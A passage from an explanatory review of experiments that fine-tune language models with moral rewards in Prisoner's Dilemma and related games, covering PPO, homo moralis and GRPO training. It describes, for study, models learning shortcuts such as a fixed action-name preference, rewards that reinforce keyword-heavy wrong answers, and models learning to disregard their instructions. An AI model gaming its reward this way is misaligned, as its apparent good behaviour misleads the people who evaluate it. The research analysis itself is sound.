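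After each response to another agent, the agent checks whether the result was good by its own standard and strengthens or weakens the virtue involved. Stenseke compared three standards: self-interest, praise and blame from others, and a mixture of selfish and selfless concerns. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same standard. The table gives average death rates over ten runs.

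| Standard | Learning from experience | Also copying others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |
| No learning | 2.45 | – |

Agents with the mixed standard had a death rate a quarter lower than agents that did not learn. Praise and blame barely helped, because other agents praised rescuers no matter how strong the current was, which encouraged recklessness. The population of agents that did not learn still changed over time, since Stenseke usually replaced dead agents with new ones whose virtues were the average of two other agents' virtues. The most self-sacrificing agents died more often, so their traits became rarer.

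Virtues can be useful in this cooperative commons, but it is easier than Cleanup because every choice has a label, such as helping or ignoring, and feedback is immediate, so credit assignment is hardly a problem. Stenseke also notes that each situation involves only one virtue, so virtues never conflict. He did not mix agents with different standards, so it is unclear whether selfish agents would have exploited the others. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposed encouraging virtues by constraining how an agent behaves instead of designing a reward, but did not test the idea.

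### Language models without a moral reward

Current language models also struggle with these games. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in new versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. The models had to discover, for example, which tools removed which kinds of waste and which apples grew back fastest. Teams of five copies of the same model played the same map five times. The copies kept notes between trials but could not communicate with each other.

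Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. Learning the rules often improved a team's results, but in Cleanup fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and in Harvest every team eventually used up the apples. When Guo and colleagues mixed different models, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for everyone, to its own detriment, but it could not stop the apples in Harvest from running out because other agents could take any it left.

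Guo and colleagues gave the models no moral reward, and each model played only three configurations of each game, so the results do not show whether training with a moral reward would help. They do suggest that understanding the problem is not enough, because the strongest model wrote about the dilemma in its notes but still ran out of apples or let others exploit it.

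## Fine-tuning a language model with a moral reward

Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with an empty table, a language model has already been trained on text about games, fairness and probably the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, so a moral reward has to change existing tendencies. In their 2024 paper, Tennant and colleagues tried this with Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes. The "it" stands for "instruction-tuned", meaning that Google had already trained the model to follow requests. Tennant and colleagues chose a small model because many agents will have to run on individual devices that cannot hold a large one.

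### One training episode

Before every move, the model receives a written prompt that describes a game with another agent, shows the 3, 0, 4, 1 payoffs in a small table, and lists both players' previous actions and points. The question is which action would achieve the highest possible score, and the model must reply with only the name of an action.

Tennant and colleagues called cooperating "action1" and defecting "action2" in the prompt, and left out any mention of cooperation, defection or the Prisoner's Dilemma. They wanted the model to work from the payoffs instead of repeating what it had learned about the game in training.

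Language models write in tokens, which are short fragments of text. Each action name is two tokens long, so the program stops every answer after two. Any answer that isn't an action name is illegal and earns a reward of −6. Tennant and colleagues did not block other tokens because they thought blocking them might hide undesirable behaviour without removing it.

An episode then runs as follows:

1. The program draws a random pair of previous moves and writes them into the prompt.
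2. The model answers, the opponent moves, and the program computes the reward for that move.
3. The two moves become the previous moves in the next prompt. If the model's answer was illegal, the opponent's record stays as it was, but the model still receives the penalty.
4. After five moves against tit-for-tat, or three against a second learning model, the program updates the model and starts a new episode.

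The main settings were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Episodes per run | 1,000 |
| Moves per episode (the batch size) | 5 against tit-for-tat, 3 against a second model |
| Penalty for betraying a cooperator | 3 |
| Penalty for an illegal answer | 6 |
| Runs per reward, with different random seeds | 5 |
| Share of the model's parameters trained | About 5% |

A run against tit-for-tat therefore has 5,000 moves, half as many as the Q-learners made in the 2023 experiments. The batch was smaller against a second model because of the limited memory of a single graphics processor.

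### How the update works

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Morri and colleagues also used to train the selfish learner in their experiments. *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for the software library that Tennant and colleagues used, divides the algorithm into three steps: the model writes an answer, a program gives the answer a single score, and the algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score usually comes from a second model trained on human preferences, but it can come from any rule that produces a number, including a moral reward.

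PPO compares each score with an estimate of the reward the model was going to get. The difference is called the advantage. If it is positive, the update makes the answer more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. PPO also limits how much a single batch can change the model, by maximising the smaller of two quantities for each token:

ratio × advantage, and (ratio kept between 0.8 and 1.2) × advantage

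The ratio is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the answer did better than expected. Raising the probability to 0.6 brings the ratio to 1.2, and raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. Limiting the update this way makes sense when a batch contains only five moves.

A second limit keeps the model close to its original state. For every token it writes, the model loses

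drift penalty = coefficient × log(probability now / probability in the original model)

With the library's default starting coefficient of 0.2, a token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.44, which is noticeable because Tennant and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a typical size of about 1. The average penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Without the penalty, a model rewarded only for its moves in a game may lose other abilities, such as writing coherent sentences.

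Tennant and colleagues trained only a small addition to the model, called a low-rank adapter. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers. Training keeps these tables fixed and adjusts two much thinner tables for each one, whose product is added to the original. A table with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns has 4 million entries. At the rank of 64 used here, its thin tables would measure 2,000 by 64 and 64 by 2,000, so training would adjust 256,000 numbers, about 6% as many. The program also saved memory by storing each entry of the fixed tables in four bits, which allow only sixteen different values.

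Adapters are also convenient because switching one off restores the original model. The library, published by Hugging Face, does this to get the original model's probabilities for the drift penalty.

### What each reward produced

The four main rewards were the game payoff, the deontological penalty, the utilitarian sum, and the game payoff combined with the deontological penalty. For each reward, the table compares the move with the highest immediate reward with what the model learned.

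| Reward | Best single move after the opponent cooperated | Best single move after the opponent defected | Result against tit-for-tat | Result against a second learning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Defect | Defect | Defects almost always | Similar |
| Deontological | Cooperate | Either | Almost never betrays a cooperator, and mostly cooperates | Similar |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate | Cooperate | Mutual cooperation | Slightly more defection |
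| Game and deontological | Cooperate | Defect | Avoids betraying a cooperator, and cooperates half the time overall | Slightly more defection |

All four results against tit-for-tat match the best single move. The deontological model cooperated more than its reward required, since it could have defected against a defector without penalty. One likely reason is that the model uses the same parameters in every situation, so a penalty that makes "action2" less likely after cooperation also makes it somewhat less likely after defection. The model also rarely faced defection in training, because tit-for-tat cooperates with any opponent that has just cooperated.

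A model that always copies its opponent's last move would produce the cooperation rate of one half seen with the combined reward, so that rate need not mean the model is indecisive. Tit-for-tat also copies, so the random moves at the start of an episode determine all later moves. If both players start by cooperating, they cooperate throughout, and if both start by defecting, they defect throughout. If only one defects at the start, the two swap roles on every move, and each cooperates half the time. When all four starting situations are equally likely, such a model cooperates on 50% of its moves and never defects against a player who has just cooperated.

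The extra defection against a second learner may be partly due to shorter training, since these runs had 3,000 moves instead of 5,000. Tennant and colleagues note that the utilitarian policy was slow to settle in general, which fits this explanation. The runs against tit-for-tat could not reveal the weakness that utilitarian Q-learners had shown against selfish partners, because tit-for-tat never exploits a steady cooperator.

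### Switching from a selfish to a moral reward

Developers will often want to correct a model that already behaves badly. Tennant and colleagues simulated this by training a model on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. They call the second half "unlearning", meaning that the model changes its priorities without losing knowledge.

Models that switched from a selfish reward to either moral reward unlearned part of their selfish strategy, both against tit-for-tat and against a second learner. They cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward from the start, but those models had twice as many training episodes with a moral reward, so this does not prove that selfish habits are especially hard to remove. In later tests, the switched models played much like the purely moral ones.

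The moral reward varied a lot for the model that switched to the utilitarian reward, and Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the slow learning of the utilitarian policy. The form of the two rewards may also contribute. PPO learns only from answers the model gives, and after 500 selfish episodes the model hardly ever gives the cooperative one. The deontological reward penalises some of its defections. If tit-for-tat responds to the random moves at the start of an episode, a constant defector will face a recent cooperator on one of its five moves on average, losing 3 points on that move and nothing on the other four. Under the utilitarian reward, defection still earns 2 or 4 points, and the model discovers that cooperation would earn 2 more only when it happens to cooperate.

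### Why the selfish model defected against tit-for-tat

The selfish result is puzzling at first, because defection is a poor strategy against tit-for-tat for anyone who cares about later rounds. In this matrix, defecting gains 1 point on the current move, whatever the opponent does. But tit-for-tat will copy the move, and its cooperation on the next round is worth 3 points more than its defection: 3 instead of 0 to a player who then cooperates, or 4 instead of 1 to a player who then defects. With a discount factor of γ, the comparison is therefore:

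value of cooperating − value of defecting = 3γ − 1

Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/3 or more. Comparing the totals for constant cooperation and constant defection leads to the same threshold:

3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ / (1 − γ), so 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, so γ ≥ 1/3

The short episodes cannot explain the result either. If tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, an agent that always cooperates earns 15 points over five moves, while one that always defects earns 8.

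Defecting against tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium here only if players give little weight to future rounds, though Tennant and colleagues describe it as a classic one. It is not an equilibrium at any discount factor above 1/3, because the defector could do better by cooperating.

The explanation probably lies in how the training assigns credit. Each reward formula in the paper contains only the payoffs from the current move. The Hugging Face library takes a list of prompts, answers and scores and attaches each score to the last token of its answer. Its advantage calculation extends only to the end of that answer and sets the value of anything afterwards to zero. A training script could add later payoffs to a move's score before passing it to the library, but the paper's formulas include no such step.

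From one move to the next, the discount factor is in effect zero, so the difference in the formula above is −1 and defection is always the better choice. The library's own discount factor defaults to 1, which gives future rewards the same weight as present ones, but it applies only between the two tokens of an answer.

The combined reward supports this explanation. With that reward, a model that gave heavy weight to future rewards would cooperate with tit-for-tat even after mutual defection, so it would cooperate on nearly all its moves rather than half of them. A later project, moralgym, used a similar combination and explicitly describes its training as single moves with an invented history. Its version of the same Gemma model learned to cooperate after every cooperation and defect after every defection.

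The selfish Q-learner in the 2023 experiments also defected against tit-for-tat, but its value estimates were meant to include the later benefit of cooperating. The language model's reward never included that benefit, so longer training would not have helped.

### What this implies for "iterated" training

The game was repeated in that the model's moves affected the opponent and therefore the prompts that came next. But the model learned each decision separately. Tennant and colleagues chose tit-for-tat partly as a "teacher" of retaliation and reciprocity. If each answer is rewarded only for its own move, a selfish model cannot learn from retaliation, because the loss is assigned to the next answer rather than to the defection that provoked it. Such a model should learn to defect against any opponent.

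This matters most when comparing the selfish and moral models. The game reward is meant to represent a selfish or rational player, but the model trained on it is also extremely short-sighted. A patient selfish model should have cooperated with a tit-for-tat opponent too, so the experiment does not show that cooperation in that setting requires a moral reward.

The moral results are less affected by crediting each move only for itself. The utilitarian and deontological rewards both favour cooperation after cooperation on a single move, so the models did not need to look ahead. But this way of assigning credit does change what "utilitarian" means here. In the slides for their conference talk, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) contrast norms that apply "here & now" with consequentialist rewards that aim at a long-term outcome for society. The utilitarian model also optimises the here and now,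 so it could not learn to punish a defector to encourage later cooperation.

To make the model take the future into account, a designer could give each move the discounted sum of its own reward and the later rewards in the episode. Even a five-move episode might be long enough to favor cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating with tit-for-tat on any of the first four moves loses 1 point and gains 2.7 on the next move. Cooperating on the fifth loses 1 point and gains nothing, because the episode ends there. Over all five moves, cooperation gains an average of 1.16 points per move, and the model could not defect only on the last one because the prompt does not number the rounds.

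The structure of the training game seems to matter for moral rewards too. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) found that moral fine-tuning affected behaviour in unrelated environments only when the training game was an iterated public goods game, not a two-player game of reciprocity. It would be useful to know how much of this difference comes from the number of players and how much from how training assigns credit to each move.

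### When the prompt and the reward disagree

According to the slides, the agent's goal comes from both prompting and fine-tuning. In the moral runs, these two sources conflict. The prompt instructs the model to get the highest possible score, but the moral rewards reinforce something else. For example, on any single move, the model gets more points by defecting but more utilitarian reward by cooperating.

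The model could resolve the conflict in several ways, and the reward does not favour one over another. It might learn to give weight to the other player's points. It might learn to ignore the request for a high score, since the same sentence appears in every training prompt and never helps to predict the reward. Or it might interpret "highest possible score" as the score over many rounds. That would be a sensible reading, and under it the moral models follow the instruction better than the selfish one when playing against tit-for-tat.

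The model may have learned something much simpler, a preference for one of the two action names. Always answering "action1" earns the maximum utilitarian reward and never incurs the deontological penalty, while always answering "action2" earns the most game reward on each move. A model could do either without reading the payoffs or the history. Of the four rewards, only the combined one requires different answers in different situations, so it provides the best evidence from training that the model used its opponent's last move.

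Later tests gave mixed evidence on whether the models had only learned to prefer one action name. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two names, the selfish model appeared to cooperate, as it would if it simply preferred "action2". But when the actions had new names, the deontological model mostly defected after a defection, so it had learned more than a fixed answer.

Training on more varied prompts can rule out some of these shortcuts. For each episode, moralgym drew new payoffs that kept the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma and varied the prompt's layout and whether the model was the row or column player. Even with this variation, the policy a model learns from a moral reward depends partly on the model. Mistral-7B, a larger model trained with the same recipe as Gemma, cooperated at least 94% of the time in every situation, even after a defection, when defecting would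 have earned it more.

The conflict between prompt and reward may also be useful. A company might ask an agent to get the best possible deal, with a moral reward meant to stop it from cheating. A designer would want the agent to keep pursuing the deal within that limit, which is closest to what the combined reward encourages, and not to learn to disregard requests in general. Training with the same request in every prompt cannot distinguish between these two lessons. Designers could distinguish between them by varying the request, for instance by sometimes asking for the highest joint score, and checking whether the model's answers change when they should.

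### Failed runs and a missing baseline

In about one in six of the early runs, the model never produced a legal answer. Tennant and colleagues left these runs out of their analysis, so the reported averages cover only runs in which the model did produce legal answers.

A run can get stuck if every answer is illegal, because every answer then earns −6. PPO learns from differences between scores, so the only remaining pressure comes from the drift penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. A larger penalty for illegal answers would not help. Tennant and colleagues also tried −15 and −100, which could cause trouble even in runs with mostly legal answers, because the program divides all scores by their typical spread. Suppose one answer in ten is illegal and the rest earn about 2 points. Rescaling then shrinks a 1-point difference between two moves to about 0.4 with a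 penalty of 6 and to about 0.03 with a penalty of 100, while the drift penalty stays the same size.

The names of the actions also made a difference. Besides "action1" and "action2", Tennant and colleagues tried pairs such as A and B, X and Y, 0 and 1, and random strings of characters. They kept the pair that gave the most stable training and the most consistent behaviour across runs. They then repeated the selfish training against tit-for-tat with the two meanings reversed. The model cooperated slightly more at first, perhaps because the original Gemma already favoured one of the names, but it again ended up defecting almost always. This suggests that the result does not depend on which of the two names means "cooperate". It does not show that the method would work equally well with other names, which matters because action names outside the laboratory will seldom be chosen for stable training.

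The most important gap is that the experiments cannot show whether moral training achieves more than telling the model what to value, which requires no training. Tennant and colleagues gave the untrained Gemma prompts describing deontological or utilitarian values, but it failed to produce legal answers, just as it had without them. The strict answer format was probably part of the problem, since the same untrained model did give legal answers when the dilemma was about cleaning a house with a flatmate. A natural next step would be to repeat the comparison with a model that can follow the format.

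## Teaching by example or by judged reasoning

Tennant and colleagues rewarded a language model for each move it made. A designer can also calculate the best moves under a written principle and train a model to imitate them, or reward a model for its explanations of its moves as well as for the moves themselves.

### The homo moralis utility

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by example. Their moral principle is *homo moralis*, which the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2013. It describes someone who wants a high payoff but also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

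utility = (1 − κ) × expected own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The moral weight κ (kappa) is 0 for a purely selfish agent. Take a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and suppose the other player cooperates with probability p. The agent's expected payoff is 3p if it cooperates and 3p + 1 if it defects. If both players made the same move, each would get 3 from cooperation or 1 from defection. So:

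utility of cooperating = (1 − κ) × 3p + 3κ

utility of defecting = (1 − κ) × (3p + 1) + κ

difference = 3κ − 1

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting once κ reaches 1/3, whatever the agent believes about the other player. The same value is the minimum discount factor that a selfish agent needs to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

Above that threshold, a *homo moralis* agent keeps cooperating with a constant defector, just as a utilitarian agent does. But it doesn't need to compare its payoff with anyone else's, because both parts of the formula use only the agent's own payoff.

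Lu and colleagues used a sequential version of the game, in which the second player sees the first player's move. A strategy therefore specifies what to do when moving first, after cooperation, and after defection. This lets a moral agent defend itself. If everyone cooperated first and returned cooperation, nobody would ever face a defector, so the moral part of the formula would not affect the response to defection, and self-interest would favour defecting in return.

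### Training on calculated answers

Lu and colleagues generated random payoffs between 0 and 100 and calculated the best strategy for a selfish agent (κ = 0) and a moral one (κ = 1/2). They built a training set of 400 examples for each agent. Every example contained the game, a step-by-step calculation and the final strategy. They selected 320 of the 400 because other motives, such as altruism or dislike of inequality, would have led to a different answer. Fine-tuning on these sets made GPT-4o more likely to reproduce such text, and the training used no reward or opponent.

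The calculations require beliefs about the other player. Lu and colleagues assumed that 33% of players cooperate when moving first, 28% cooperate after the first player cooperates, and 11% cooperate after the first player defects. These are the average guesses people made in an earlier experiment. The table shows how often people and models cooperated across six sets of payoffs.

| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
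|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be selfish | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be moral | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned to be selfish | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned to be moral | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Untuned GPT-4o cooperated about three times as often as people and barely responded to incentives. When moving first, people cooperated between 18% and 43% of the time depending on the payoffs, and GPT-4o between 94% and 100%. The format may partly explain GPT-4o's behavior, since a limit of 20 characters per answer left no room for calculation. Two OpenAI models that reason before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, so not all language models cooperate excessively.

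Unlike the experiments with Gemma, these include a comparison with instructed models. Instructions did not make GPT-4o selfish, but they made it about as cooperative as moral fine-tuning did. These averages therefore give little evidence that the moral training achieved anything.

One set of payoffs gives better evidence that the moral model learned more than a preference for cooperation. Mutual cooperation gives each player 45, but if only one player defects, the two receive 90 and 10, an average of 50. Under the assumed beliefs, a *homo moralis* agent's best strategy is therefore to defect when moving first and to cooperate after a defection, though cooperating first and always defecting second is almost as good. When the other player cooperated first, untuned GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time, compared with 32% for the moral model. In a variant without cues about the agent's identity,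 the moral model chose the best strategy every time.

Lu and colleagues also estimated which utility function best fitted each model's choices in this game and two others. Their formula includes κ and the envy and guilt penalties described earlier.

| Player | Envy | Guilt | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned to be selfish | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
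| Fine-tuned to be moral | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral model's κ came close to the intended 0.5, but the model kept much of GPT-4o's guilt, which was not part of the training utility. The selfish model's κ moved away from its target of zero. That model also cooperated whenever it moved first, although the assumed beliefs justify this for only one of the six sets of payoffs. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because many of the examples they selected had cooperation as the best first move.

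The written reasoning in the examples was not entirely reliable either. In the published template for the moral agent, the rule for responding to a defection applies the moral term in the wrong case. An agent that cooperates first and follows this rule literally would also cooperate after a defection in all six games. The trained model did the opposite in five of them, so it probably learned more from the answers than from the stated rule.

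### Car crashes and prices

Lu and colleagues then tested the models on problems unlike their training games. When a self-driving car had to kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, all three versions of GPT-4o always judged it right to save the pedestrians, so this question could not distinguish them.

The models differed more when asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives. With a family member on board, the moral model answered 66 on average and the selfish model 20. With a coworker on board, the moral model answered 67 and the selfish model 87.5. The moral model was impartial, as intended, but untuned GPT-4o gave similar answers of 66 and 71. The selfish model's answers are hard to explain by self-interest, because with a family member on board it gave a score of 0 to a car that protects its passengers.

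In a pricing game, two copies of the same model sold competing products for 300 rounds. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. The table shows average prices at the end of three runs.

| Models | Prompt discouraging unprofitable moves | Prompt encouraging price cuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untuned | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Fine-tuned to be selfish | $1.73 | $1.48 |
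| Fine-tuned to be moral | $1.64 | $1.44 |

Lu and colleagues consider the moral model's low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but their utility formula predicts high prices. Although the low prices may be good for customers, the players in this game are the two firms, and each firm would like both to charge $1.93. In a single round with the same demand function, two *homo moralis* firms with κ = 1/2 would settle at about $1.71, well above the competitive price.

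### Rewarding the words and the choice

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) aimed to train a model's reasoning as well as its decisions. They took 680 scenarios from the existing MoralChoice collection, each with two possible actions and no clear right answer. For every scenario, they had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and they used the action it chose each time as a label.

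In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Claude's utilitarian answer was to kill the soldier, and its answers under the other two theories were to refuse. An and Du drew only on the 171 scenarios where the three theories disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, separately on each theory with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes four answers to each prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the rewards are 5, 3, −1 and −1, the average is 1.5, so the first two answers become more likely and the others less likely. Unlike PPO, GRPO needs no separate estimate of the expected reward.

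An answer earned 3 points for choosing the labelled action, lost 1 point for choosing the other action, and lost 3 points if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2 points. The reward for reasoning therefore depended only on keywords, and no model judged the arguments during training.

An and Du argue that the moral keywords cannot produce superficial alignment, because a wrong choice earns at most 1 point and a right one at least 3. The argument holds only when a group of four answers contains both choices. If all four choose the wrong action, they get the same action reward, and their total rewards differ only by keywords. GRPO then reinforces the wrong answer that uses the most keywords.

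### Why a score of 0.964 is not 96% agreement

The best scores on the unseen scenarios were as follows.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics lowered the virtue score. An and Du suggest that the model already favoured virtue ethics too strongly to improve, but its starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room, and their explanation does not account for a decline.

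The scores are not percentages of correct answers. An and Du first calculate a raw score s for each theory, essentially the share of its labelled actions that the model chooses. They then apply a softmax function, which makes the three scores add up to 1:

score = e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) for all three theories)

A smaller constant τ (tau) makes the function exaggerate differences more. The article gives neither τ nor the raw scores. With τ = 1, a model that matched every utilitarian label and no others would score only 0.576. τ must be below about 0.24 to produce the reported results.

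Suppose τ is 0.1, and the model initially agrees with 40% of the utilitarian labels, 40% of the deontological ones and 50% of the virtue ones. Its scores are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, almost exactly those reported before training. If utilitarian agreement then rises to 80% and the other two are both at 40%, the utilitarian score becomes 0.96. With τ = 0.05, 60% utilitarian agreement would give the same score. That is 30 of the 50 scenarios, compared with about 25 from tossing a coin.

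An and Du also picked each model's best score on the test scenarios during training, which favours lucky results. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then fell. The utilitarian model's preferences clearly shifted, but the size of the shift is unknown.

### Letting a model judge the argument

Counting keywords does not distinguish good arguments from bad ones, so other researchers use a language model as the judge and convert its judgment into a score. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the model being trained judges whether an answer meets a set of moral criteria. The answer earns 2.5 points if "yes" is clearly more probable than "no", loses 1 point if "no" is more probable by a certain margin, and loses half a point otherwise.

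*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) compares a moral reward for moves with a reward for reasoning, each added to the game payoff in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4, partly on whether it supported the chosen move. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the two rewards worked about equally well in written dilemmas, and both made the model much more resistant to prompts that gave it an unethical persona. Both also reduced its accuracy on a standard test of moral judgement from 78% to 66.5%. The model cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so it had little to learn about cooperation from the game.

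With a Gemma model of two billion parameters, the reward for moves worked better. Singh calls this an "articulacy–commitment gap", in which a small model learns moral language without moral behaviour. The evidence for this is weak, because the judge gave the small model's answers nearly identical scores, and a model can learn neither language nor behaviour from a reward that hardly varies. Singh also did not check the judge's scores against human moral judgements.

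In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) provide stronger evidence that a model's moral arguments can change without its judgement improving. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy the two duties in each. A four-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared them in pairs, and its preferences served as the reward.

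The model began using more words like "must" and "should" and fewer like "because" and "though". On ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often, sided with the person telling the story about as often as before, and became less accurate at identifying the morals of fables, falling from 56.5% to 53.4%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt.

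Only a few of these measures would have revealed the problem. Someone who read the arguments or checked that the verdicts were stable would have concluded that the model's moral reasoning had improved.

### What each method leaves unstated

| Method | What the designer specifies | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for moves | A reward formula | Which of several habits the model has learned |
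| Calculated examples | A utility function and beliefs about others | Whether the model applies the utility outside its training games |
| Labels and keywords | The theories and a word list | How the labelling model interprets each theory |
| Judged reasoning | Criteria for the judge | The judge's own moral views and taste in style |

A written utility function is the easiest of these to dispute. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu value the method because an evaluator can check how much weight a model gives to envy, guilt or universal rules and compare that with the weight people give them. They do not claim that Kantian reasoning is the one true morality.

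The assumed beliefs deserve the same scrutiny, because they can change the right answer. In one of the selfish agent's examples, the payoff is 81 for mutual cooperation, 38 for mutual defection, 34 for cooperating alone and 90 for defecting alone. If 28% of players return cooperation, as Lu and colleagues assume, the average payoff is 47.2 for cooperating first and 43.7 for defecting first. If fewer than about 21% returned it, defecting first would be better, and the example would teach an equally selfish agent to defect first.

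The hidden assumptions in MoralReason are moral. A utilitarian might well refuse to kill the wounded soldier, since armies that kill the wounded give their enemies a reason to do the same. A model trained on Claude's label learns Claude's version of utilitarianism. Claude also labelled the unseen scenarios, so a high score on them shows only that the model has learned to predict that version.

Feedback could also state the reason for a correction. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a moral judge, possibly a human, responds to a violation by naming the obligation and the fact that created it. The agent applies that reason whenever the same morally relevant facts recur. The judge may still be wrong, but the agent cannot earn approval just by sounding moral, because the reason directly determines what it does.

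## Testing whether the behaviour carries over to new games and situations

A language model that cooperates after moral training may have learned the principle behind the reward, such as raising the joint payoff. It may instead cooperate out of habit and help the other player even when another move would raise the joint payoff more. Or it may respond to a surface cue, such as the name "action1" or a position in the payoff table. In Tennant and colleagues' training game, a utilitarian model would earn the same reward in all three cases.

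To tell these apart, researchers have to change the game or the prompt. The table shows what a model trained on the utilitarian reward would then do.

| Test | Principle | Habit of cooperating | Surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training game, unchanged | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Training game, with the names swapped or the payoff table reversed | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, if the test changes the cue it relies on |
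| A game where a lone defection raises the total, against a constant cooperator | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A game where both players do best by "defecting" together, against random play | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

Tennant and colleagues ran versions of all these tests except the one against a constant cooperator.

A model that always cooperates also satisfies the deontological reward's rule, so a low number of violations doesn't show that the model uses its opponent's last move. To test this, one must also compare how the model treats an opponent who has just defected with how it treats one who has just cooperated.

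Reliance on surface cues is a common problem in reinforcement learning. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drive generalisation. Action names are highly salient in a prompt where only the last pair of moves changes.

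### Four new games

Tennant and colleagues trained their models only on the Prisoner's Dilemma, then tested them on that game and four others. Each cell below gives the model's payoff first.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the model cooperates | Only the model defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
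| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, and neither gets anything from going alone. "Cooperate" and "defect" are only labels for the two concerts. The same words are also only labels in Defective Coordination, where both players want to choose "defect" together.

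The test prompts called the actions "action3" and "action4" so that the models could not rely on the names from training. The opponent played at random, so each model had to respond to both cooperation and defection. Each trained model played ten episodes of five moves in every game. There were five training runs per reward, so each result is based on 250 moves.

In all five games, the deontological models almost never defected against a player who had just cooperated. They mostly defected when the other player had just defected, so they had learned more than to give the same answer every time.

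However, the model could simply be copying its opponent's last action rather than following a rule against betrayal. The prompt names that action, and a model that repeats the name will never betray a recent cooperator, whatever the actions are called. Copying is a sensible strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in Defective Coordination. If the model answers "cooperate" with "cooperate" there, it follows the rule as the formula states it, but it and its random opponent average 0.5 points each, instead of the 2 each they would have averaged if it had defected. A prompt that described the effect of the opponent's last move instead of naming it would help to separate the rule from copying.

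The utilitarian models cooperated essentially all the time, whatever the game and whatever the opponent had just done. In Defective Coordination this was a serious mistake. Joint defection gives the players 8 points between them and joint cooperation gives 2, while a mismatch gives nothing. Against an opponent that plays each action half the time, the expected joint payoffs are:

cooperating = (2 + 0) / 2 = 1

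defecting = (0 + 8) / 2 = 4

The utilitarian models therefore lost 3 points of expected utilitarian reward on every move, or 15 over a five-move episode.

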